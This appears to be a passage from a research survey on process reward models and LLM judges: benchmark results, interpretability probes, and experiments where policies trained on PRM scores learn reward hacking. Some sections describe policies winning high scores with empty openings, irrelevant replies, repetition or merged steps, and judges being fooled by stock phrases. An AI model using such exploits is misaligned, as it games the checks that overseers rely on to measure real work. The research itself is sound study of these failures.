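| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

Reasoning helped every model, and greatly helped the small ones in mathematics. Qwen3 8B has no special training as a PRM, but with reasoning on it does about as well as the 7B Qwen PRM. Gemini hardly improved, perhaps because it is prompted to write a critique with reasoning on or off and already does enough working there.

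The 72B Qwen PRM scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, close to the best general models, but only 37.4 on LSR-Ben. It was trained on mathematics, and much of what it learned evidently doesn't carry over. The four best PRMs on LSR-Ben missed an average of 67% of errors caused by false beliefs about the subject, compared with 29% for the four best general models. Reasoning doesn't help with every kind of problem, though, and on analogies it lowered the F1 of Qwen3 4B from 37.9 to 28.4.

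GPT-5.5 scores lower on ProcessBench than o1-mini, a 2024 model that is much worse at mathematics, probably because GPT-5.5 is stricter. In LSR-Ben's flawed solutions, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off flagged a step before the labelled error 42% of the time and missed the error 18% of the time. For the 72B Qwen PRM, the figures were 17% and 57%. An early flag may be a false alarm or a real fault that the annotators let pass, but either one lowers the F1 score, so ProcessBench is a poor way to rank the strongest models.

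### Checking proofs

The models differ more on harder problems. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. GPT-5 located the first error with an F1 of 69.7, compared with 37.3 for the 72B Qwen PRM. Llama 3.3 70B can also write critiques, but it scored only 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench, because it accepted nearly every step.

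In one of these solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. An open verifier with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Catching this error requires checking what the argument has established, but not a long calculation.

GPT-5 did better, with an F1 of 75.7, when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step instead of only the position of the first error, but some weaker models did worse. Finding the first error is hard partly because it takes several correct verdicts in a row. Chi and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 labelled 94.1% of the steps correctly in synthetic logic problems but located the first error in only 82.5% of the problems. The need for consecutive correct verdicts may be enough to explain this gap, because if the verdicts are independent, three in a row at 94.1% are all correct only 83%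 of the time. Chi and Wang conclude instead that locating the error involves more than ordinary step classification.

Pandit and colleagues also compared longer reasoning with more votes. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its F1 at labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort assessments barely helped. A vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. GenPRM's errors on the easier ProcessBench solutions may vary more from run to run, which would explain why eight runs raised its score by five points.

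For proofs, requiring unanimity may be better. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight assessments do. Suppose a single assessment accepts a flawed proof 70% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time. If the assessments are independent, a majority of eight accepts the flawed proof 81% of the time, while the unanimity rule accepts it only 6% of the time but also rejects a third of sound proofs. This verifier's F1 was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5, but the difference can't be attributed to the unanimity rule alone, because the verifier's training also rewarded analyses that agreed with experts'.

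### Empty openings and words of doubt

Generative verifiers also make mistakes unrelated to difficult mathematics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. The judge, a 72B Qwen model, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and only announced that a solution would follow, but the judge kept accepting them.

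The researchers then tried ten such empty responses, including stock opening phrases and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. None contains an answer, so a judge should reject them all. On average, the 72B Qwen model accepted 67%, Llama 3 70B 81%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude Sonnet 4 12% and o1 6%. All of these models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

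Making the judge reason first was not a reliable defence. When the 72B Qwen model wrote out its reasoning and took a vote over five assessments, its average acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51%, but its rate on GSM8K rose from 88% to 96%. For the 7B Qwen model, the average rose from 13% to 40%. Removing the question worked far better, cutting the larger model's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. Perhaps the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without properly considering it. Without the question, it can only compare the response with the reference. On open-ended questions, though, where a judge often needs to see the question, removing it lowered the rate only from 62% to 50%.

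To fix this fault, the researchers kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. A 7B Qwen model trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. The ordinary examples accounted for most of the improvement, since training on them alone had already lowered the rate to 1.1%. The fragments mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests cover only responses with no content, so they don't show whether ending a real but faulty solution with a stock phrase, such as a claim to have checked the answer, also makes a model more likely to accept it.

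Words that express certainty or doubt can mislead a judge too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark in which GPT-4o added such words to answers without changing whether they were right. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, 90% with words of certainty added and 48% with words of doubt added. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 95%, 94% and 92%. People judged the answers by whether they were correct.

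Some of the added phrases, such as a statement that no definitive answer is possible, are close to refusals, so there is some reason for a judge to reject them. The effect of confident wording is more informative, because it slightly lowered acceptance instead of raising it. This fits the PRMBench results, where the Qwen PRM rejected confident falsehoods more often than any other type of error.

EMBER covers factual questions and simple instructions, so it provides little direct evidence about reasoning. But reasoning traces are full of expressions of doubt, especially where the policy checks its own work. If PRMs share the bias against such expressions, this may partly explain why they often reject solutions that correct themselves. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to steps in error-free traces would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the mistake.

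### Does the critique explain the verdict?

A verifier can reach the right verdict and give a bad reason for it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' reasons for preferring one of two responses match people's. They split human reviewers' explanations into separate points, had each model list five reasons for its choice, and calculated the share of the reviewers' points that these reasons matched. The best models matched only about 40%.

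OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's match with the reviewers was almost 50% lower. In one example, the task was to write advertisements of no more than 100 characters. o3 compared their lengths with the limit, while o3-mini praised a response for its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their lengths.

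With a match of 40%, the other reasons may still be valid points that the reviewers left out. Changes during training are more informative. When the researchers rewarded a Qwen3 model only for correct verdicts, its match with human reasons fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the reviewers' reasons, so that a correct verdict with no matching reason earned nothing. This raised the match to 37%. On creative writing, with different reviewers, the match rose only from 24% to 25%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%. The combined reward also improved the verdicts, with a 14-billion-parameter model scoring 79.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% after training on verdicts alone. Rewarding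 only the reasons failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

Part of the problem is that a reward model can easily guess the better of two responses. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B reward model. A PRM judging a single step of mathematics also has only two options, so it too could be right for the wrong reason.

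Their remedy is to reward critiques that resemble human ones. They measure resemblance with F1 rather than recall, the share of human points that a critique covers, and report that rewarding recall tends to cause reward hacking. Recall has no penalty for extra points, so a model can gain by listing as many objections as possible, or by rewording one objection until a version matches. F1 also takes account of unmatched points. If a reviewer made two points and the critique makes ten that include both, recall is 1 but F1 is only 0.33.

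Human critiques are expensive, and models are not yet a good substitute for them. On 49 critiques labelled by the researchers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 73% of the time when it judged the critique directly and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. *Judging the Justification* (2026) tries to avoid the need for human explanations by sampling several judgements with the same correct verdict and training the judge to prefer the one whose reasoning best supports the verdict. This should make critiques easier to check, but the judge may still reach a verdict first and then generate a good argument for it.

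*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes detecting such rationalisation by changing an irrelevant cue, such as the name attached to a response, while keeping the texts the same. If the verdict changes but the critique still refers only to the texts, it has left out the cue that changed the verdict.

There is good evidence that GenPRM's written analysis affects its verdict. F1 fell from 80.5 to 66.5 when the trained model skipped the analysis and relied on the program and its output. This doesn't show that the verdict depends on the specific fault named in the analysis, because the extra text could also help by giving the model more computation before it answers.

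*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how verdicts and justifications affect each other in a fact-checking model that can fill in the parts of a text in any order. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification around it, the justification still supported the correct answer in 44% of cases. When they varied the justification instead, the verdict depended strongly on its quality. Without these interventions, the model usually settled on a verdict early, wrote a justification, and then relied on that justification. GenPRM writes its critique before its verdict, so only the second experiment would be easy to repeat on it. One could insert a false objection into GenPRM's analysis of a correct step and see whether the verdict changes from "Yes" to "No".

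## What do probes of a model's internal activations show?

A discriminative reward model returns a score without an explanation, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to find out what produced it. In models that predict human preferences, they have found features for formatting that change the score. Nobody seems to have shown the same for any feature of mathematical reasoning. Most studies of reasoning have probed the policy rather than the reward model, and in those studies the length and wording of the text often predict success almost as well as the activations do.

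### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Most probes are linear, meaning they turn a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation into a probability. The researcher has to choose the property to probe for in advance and needs labelled examples of it. The head of a discriminative reward model has the same form, but its builders usually train the layers beneath it as well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large set of features, often tens of thousands, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. In a common version, the features z and the reconstruction x̂ of an activation x are

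z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Vz + b,

where W, V and b are learned and TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂. Because each activation gets so few features, a feature often comes to stand for one recognisable thing, such as bold text.

To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and usually have a language model describe what the passages have in common. The description is only a guess. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a feature that responds only to the word "wait" can separate reasoning traces from other text, because traces often contain that word.

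### A reward model made of features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, r = Σ wᵢzᵢ. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the layers above it and added a linear head. They then trained the head and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the SAE fixed. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

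An active feature in SARM adds exactly wᵢzᵢ to the score, so its direct effect is known, unlike that of a direction found by a probe. Its meaning is less certain. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as calculations and programming, but two of the three passages printed for it end in a boxed answer, so it may partly respond to finished answers. Another positive feature supposedly concerns ethics, but its passages include a routine offer to answer more questions. Features with negative weights included ones for offensive language and harmful advice.

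The training method adds to this uncertainty. The SAE learned its features from the original Llama's activations, and the reward training then changed those activations without any penalty for making the features harder to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and hardly changed for other responses. Under the formula, a larger weight always raises the score wherever the feature is active, so this pattern shows that the feature was active mainly on the intended responses, in a benchmark that was not used to choose it.

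SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a set of preference tests, compared with 71.8 for a larger Skywork reward model. On the maths part, it scored 63.9 and a version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the SAE scored 64.5, so the learned features evidently gave no advantage there.

### Finding the training pairs that matter

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in two reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They gave each feature the score

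s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activations on the preferred and rejected responses. C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps a feature that was active only once from getting an extreme score.

The top feature scored 0.59. GPT-4o described it as representing content that takes part in or promotes harmful behaviour, yet a positive score means the feature was more active in the preferred, safer responses. Perhaps refusals activate it by naming the harm they refuse to help with, in which case GPT-4o correctly identified the topic but mistook the content's attitude towards it.

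Shi and colleagues changed the training data instead of the activations. They used 32 safety features to rank the preference pairs, reversed the labels of the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, and trained new reward models. These are the results for the smaller model when they reversed 5% of the labels:

| How they chose the pairs | Safety accuracy (%) | Chat accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
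| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features worked well for finding the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs also raised safety accuracy, to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for removing pairs at random. But this doesn't show that the original reward model's score depended on those features, because the new models learned only from the altered labels. A search for typical refusal phrases might have found many of the same pairs, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

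SARM and *SAFER* both use preference or safety data, not long reasoning. They provide methods that researchers could apply to a PRM, but little evidence about what a PRM responds to.

### Switching off format features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited the activations. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses, each in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text, and in plain text with the same words. They found the ten SAE features whose activity increased most strongly and consistently on the Markdown versions. In six preference models with 8 billion parameters each, they set these features to zero, put the reconstructed activations back and let the model finish scoring.

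The test pairs a correct response with a wrong one. The correct response has better formatting than the wrong one in the easy pairs, the same formatting in the normal pairs, and worse formatting in the hard pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten format features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
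| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The SAE's imperfect reconstruction shifts the scores even when no feature is removed. Random errors of this kind would pull all three accuracies toward 50%, which would also lower the first column and raise the last. They are unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because accuracy on the normal pairs barely fell, and two models that started above 50% on the hard pairs still improved.

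This is causal evidence that format features affect the score, consistent with the earlier result from swapping boxed answers and headings. But the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank only from 42 to 30 points, so most of the effect of style remained.

Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations was much cruder. Sun and colleagues attribute its poor results to format and content being entangled in the activations. But two of the six models then scored about 20% on the easy pairs and 81% on the hard ones, which looks more like the subtraction overcorrected and made them favour plain text.

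*BiasReducer* (2026) learns a similar coordinate for length from a reward model's activations, and uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to determine which direction along it corresponds to longer text. The same approach could help resolve the conflicting results about length in PRMs by testing whether a PRM's score changes when only that coordinate changes.

### A large contribution may not be a cause

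Besides its attention block, each layer of a transformer has an MLP, which processes each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running total. If the head is linear, the score therefore splits exactly into one term per block:

r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + β,

where w is the head's weight vector, h₀ is the starting activation, aₗ and mₗ are what the two blocks in layer l add, and β is a constant. Attribution means reading off these terms. Activation patching means replacing one block's output with its output on a different response, running the rest of the model and recording the change in score.

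Attribution and patching can disagree. Suppose an early block detects an arithmetic error and a late block uses that information to lower the score. Attribution assigns the early block no contribution, although changing its output would change the score. If another late block can compensate for the loss of the first one, patching that first late block may have no effect, even though attribution assigns it a large contribution.

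In *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared attribution with patching on two 8-billion-parameter preference models. The rank correlation between a block's attribution and its patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, but patching the first MLP changed the score most, by 30 points.

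These averages come from only three pairs of responses per model. The 30-point figure is also suspiciously large, because responses in that kind of pair differ by 6.4 points on average. Putting the first MLP's output for one text into the processing of another probably creates activations that no real text would produce. So the experiment is a good reason not to treat attribution as causal evidence, but it doesn't reliably identify the causes.

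In another experiment, Nadaf added directions for concepts such as agreement and confidence to Skywork's activations, and the score rose almost linearly with the amount added. Each slope was 2.8 to 3.0 times the direction's alignment with w. Adding a direction just before a linear head should produce this result, so the experiment revealed little beyond the alignment itself. The confidence and hedging directions both raised the score, although the concepts are near opposites. The directions may share something else, such as the general quality of the responses used to find them.

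*reward-lens* can score individual steps but can't yet attribute a step's score to parts of the model. A search for attribution or activation-patching studies of trained PRMs found none. The closest work is *The Validation Gap* (2025), which patches attention heads in small language models prompted to check arithmetic and uses randomly chosen heads as a control. The patches multiply the attention weights by more than three. Since a head's weights normally add up to one, these patches can show that a head is able to influence error detection, but not how much it does so in normal use.

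### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that what looks like a reasoning feature can be something simpler. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from reinforcement learning runs, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. Because the activations came from a language model, the study doesn't show what happens inside a reward model.

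The silhouette score measures how well the two groups of responses separate. It is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 across all 16,384 features, and 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that distinguished the groups and projected those into a plot. The second figure is partly circular, because they chose the features for separating the same responses.

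Classifiers that used no activations could partly separate the high-reward responses from the low-reward ones. The measure here is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-reward response gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only weighted counts of words and short phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out responses. Length, whether the reasoning block was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer together reached 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward responses and 69% of the low-reward ones, and that difference alone gives an AUC of 0.65.

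Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution was complete. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the difference is visible in the text. The 0.70 has an error of ±0.20, so it is compatible with anything from chance (0.50) to 0.90. Removing digits and answer-formatting words from the text hardly affected the word-based classifier, so other words must differ too, perhaps because the groups contain different kinds of problems. The paper gives no AUC for the SAE features, so it is unclear whether the activations contain any information that the text does not.

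An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups, with a silhouette score of 0.02 even when the researchers selected the 50 features that differed most between them. Selecting and plotting features therefore can't have produced the 0.79 on their own. That score apparently required an SAE trained on these particular responses, which is why Nagilla and colleagues regard it as a fit to that sample.

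### What a probe has to beat

Surface baselines predict whether reasoning is correct from word counts or length, without using the model's activations. A probe for correct reasoning is informative only to the extent that it outperforms the best of these baselines, and it can also succeed too easily in several other ways.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict whether a 2.6-billion-parameter policy would answer correctly, using its activations before the answer. The first test cut each response at the line for the final answer. But on one set of logic questions, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could check an answer instead of predicting one. Some of Kirin's earlier results were also too high because material from the same question appeared in both the training and test data.

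The revised test uses only the first 48 tokens of responses that haven't yet given an answer. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the policy gave to its own tokens. The probe could still be detecting which questions are hard. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities plus simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did.

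To control for difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong responses to the same question. The probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it evidently detected more than difficulty. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 64% and 84%. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was available in the visible text without the activations.

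When the examples come from several datasets, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends also testing how well the probe can identify the dataset. If it identifies the dataset as well as it predicts the type of reasoning, it may only be detecting the dataset. Researchers can remove format statistically and retrain the probe, but this may also remove information about the reasoning, because format and reasoning overlap.

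Probes of activations sometimes clearly outperform models that use only the text. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to catch unsafe items that safety classifiers had missed. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe of the classifier's activations caught more of these items than a word-based model did, by at least 21.6 percentage points. Like a reward model, a safety classifier evaluates a prompt and a response, so this result is some reason to expect that a probe of a PRM could also detect more than surface features.

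How much activations improve a probe's predictions depends on what it is predicting. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations added about 3 points or less to what the prompt already revealed about whether an answer would be correct, but 7.4 points for whether the model would refuse or make something up. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its activations must encode that, whereas correctness depends on facts that the model may not represent. Likewise, a reward model's activations must determine its score, but they don't have to encode whether the reasoning is valid.

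*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) probes a model that judges programs, and it separates whether the program is correct from whether the model's verdict is correct. One of its methods also compares passing and failing programs for the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. A study of process reward models (PRMs) would need both precautions. If a probe could detect that a step was wrong when the PRM scored it highly, the PRM would contain information about the error that its score didn't reflect.

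Attempts to improve a policy by editing its activations have had mixed results. Kirin tried pushing the policy's activations along directions found by probes, but this never improved its answers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Latent Reward Steering*. They trained a small reward model to predict the final result from ten SAE features of a 7-billion-parameter policy, then adjusted those features when the predicted reward or the policy's confidence was low. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 79.4% to 83.8%. Across 398 matched problems, the method corrected 17.3% of the answers and spoiled 7.8%. Adjusting the features at every token, rather than selectively, lowered accuracy on two of the six benchmarks, so timing also mattered.

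### Locating the failure in a long trace

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested probes on long traces by Qwen3 policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026). They decided in advance that a probe's AUC had to be 0.05 higher than that of the best baseline using only surface features of the text to count as evidence that the activations contained extra information. A probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81 for both policies. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the policy backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller policy and 0.77 for the larger one, so the probe beat it by less than the required margin.

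They also wanted to find the step where a trace became unrecoverable. They sampled continuations from points along the trace and labeled the first point after which the success rate never again rose above 10%. Like a Monte Carlo label, this label reflects the predicted chance of success, so the step it marks needn't be the first one that contains an error.

The surface baseline used only the number of steps in a trace. It always picked a step at the same fraction of the length, because traces usually became unrecoverable about 70% to 75% of the way through. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, a probe trained specifically to find the step where this happened failed to beat the baseline in all ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it, but only under one of two training settings. The tests of error location described earlier need the same baseline, because a PRM could also gain accuracy by learning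 where errors usually occur.

Two probes reading the same activations can also rank wrong traces differently. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the researchers compared wrong traces that had become unrecoverable partway through with wrong traces that could still have been rescued at the end. A probe trained on final answers gave the unrecoverable trace the higher score in 76% of comparisons, while a probe trained on the success rates of continuations did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in design, so the training labels may not be the only reason for the gap.

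These negative results have two limits. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so many may be off by a few steps. In about half of the traces, the activations used for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more, and that the activations may contain more information about the failing step than these probes recovered.

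## What happens when a model is trained or selected to raise the score?

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy to raise the score of a Skywork PRM. The average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 3–4% of the problems. This PRM's score is supposed to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so by the end it was at least twenty times too high.

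Tests that edit existing solutions can easily miss this kind of failure, because nobody selected those solutions for their scores. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong optimisation later tends to move the policy towards text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where the score can depend mostly on features that used to accompany good work but no longer do.

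### High scores and almost no right answers

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on problems from AIME 2024 using GRPO. This method samples several solutions to each problem, makes those that score above the group's average more likely, and makes the rest less likely. The PRM's score was the only reward.

With the 7B Qwen PRM as the scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM had learned to find the first wrong step, and this sentence contains none, so the high score was in a sense correct. A real attempt is riskier because any step could get a low score, and under the minimum rule the lowest step score becomes the score for the whole solution. The reward did not require progress. The generative judge that accepted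 empty opening phrases had the same weakness, even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

These conditions strongly favored reward hacking, because the policy was tiny and the problems were so hard that almost everything it wrote was wrong. If 3% of solutions are right, 78% of groups of eight contain no right solution. An answer check gives every solution in such a group the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A PRM still gives them different scores, and the policy learns whatever separates the high-scoring wrong solutions from the low-scoring ones. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a run with an answer check, and a policy this weak might have stayed near zero with any reward. The rise in the score is therefore better evidence of hacking than the low accuracy.

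### How much of the gain was wording?

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned from the Skywork PRM by having its solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

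Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but they don't show that it reflects better reasoning. Besides logic, rewording preserves features such as the number of steps, their order and the kinds of equation they contain. A policy could raise its score with longer, more elaborate solutions that are still wrong, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's reasoning as elaborate but flawed. They also don't report how rewording affects the untrained policy's solutions, so the 43% is a rough figure.

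In their earlier tests on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the Skywork PRM's score by an average of only 0.02. The drop from rewording after training was about eight times as large. The comparison is a bit rough because the earlier tests used the 7B Skywork PRM and the training run used the 1.5B version.

The Qwen PRM is a cleaner case because the same model appears in both experiments. Its scores barely changed when solutions were reworded and changed strongly when numbers were altered, yet it gave full marks to an empty sentence. The edits gave no warning of this because none of them produced a solution without content. Searching for token strings that inflate the score gave no better warning, since the search worked very well on the small Skywork PRM but failed on the Qwen PRM.

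### Why adding up step scores favours talk over solutions

Training can fail partly because of how the method uses the scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the sum of all the rewards from that point on. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main reason training on PRM scores fails, and propose crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on instead. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its credit, and every later step gets zero.

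The table shows one of their training examples, a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only describe what to do, and the other six do the calculation. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong.

| Step | Kind | PRM score | Credit by adding | Credit by worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
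| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

(The last column applies the rule exactly. Training used a smoothed version.)

When the scores are added up, all three planning steps get positive credit and all six solving steps get negative credit, including step 4, which the PRM scored at 0.90. The policy therefore learns to plan and then stop before solving anything. The PRM's scores may be reasonable, since nothing is wrong with the planning. Under the worst-score rule, extra harmless steps can't make up for a bad one.

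When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model was trained on the sum of the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the worst-score rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

Training on PRM scores also made the policy better at mathematics, which is the strongest evidence here that such training can work, at least for a while. Without answer checks, average accuracy rose from 39.5% to 48.3%. (The paper prints 49.3%, but the five scores average 48.3%.) A policy trained only on answer checks also reached 48.3%, but it needed roughly three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The other two base models improved as well.

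The hacking came back at step 270. The policy began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or empty ones, and the PRM scored them highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so the score can't reflect the missing solution. They saw the problem in every run that used PRM scores alone. Their reported accuracies come from the best saved version of each policy. Picking that version requires problems with known answers, because the PRM's score kept rising even as the replies became useless.

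Even a small choice in how the reward is calculated can create a new hack. Training methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that the policy learns from how much better than usual a solution is. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average reward once for every step, solutions with more steps lost more. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. This avoided step-by-step scoring, because a PRM that scores only one step per solution is in effect an ORM.

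### Does an answer check prevent it?

Giving the policy answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 problems, alongside the PRM scores and the worst-score rule, raised the average to 53.3% and kept training stable. The stability is probably the more important result, since most of the five-point gain comes from AMC 2023, where the policy solved nine more of the 40 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 0.6 points.

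An answer check isn't a complete defence either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the answer checks but doubled the weight on the PRM's scores, and training collapsed at step 365. A few long, highly repetitive responses ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them, and within five updates the repetition took over. When the researchers treated such responses as wrong, the policy learned forms of repetition that their measure didn't detect.

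Repetition was also the main symptom in *Linking Process to Outcome*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths policy on 57,000 problems. One run used scores from an ordinary PRM, and another used scores from PQM, which learns to rank steps. In both, the score rose quickly while accuracy on MATH500 collapsed, and the responses became very long and almost entirely repetitive.

The number of phrases like "let's check" per 1,000 tokens grew little or not at all in the two collapsing runs, even though a reward model could easily come to associate such phrases with careful work. The responses became much longer, so they still contained more of these phrases in total, but the policies evidently didn't get their high scores by showing signs of reflection at a higher rate.

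The paper's own method, conditional reward modelling, held up much better. Its PRM estimates h(t), the chance that step t puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right, which is the product of all the 1 − h(t) terms. Whether adding up step rewards is a mistake therefore depends on what the total means.

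The paper credits this link to the final outcome for the method's robustness, but a simpler feature of the formula may matter just as much. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. Repeating a harmless step with h = 0.02 a hundred times would lower the policy's total by 2 points. Under an ordinary PRM whose scores are simply added, a hundred repetitions of a step that scores 0.98 would raise the total by 98.

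The table shows accuracy after training, in percent. The average covers six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.9 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 36.6 |
| Worst-score rule | 76.0 | 42.2 |
| Answer check only | 76.2 | 43.7 |
| Conditional reward model | 77.8 | 48.5 |
| Conditional reward model and answer check | 80.4 | 49.7 |

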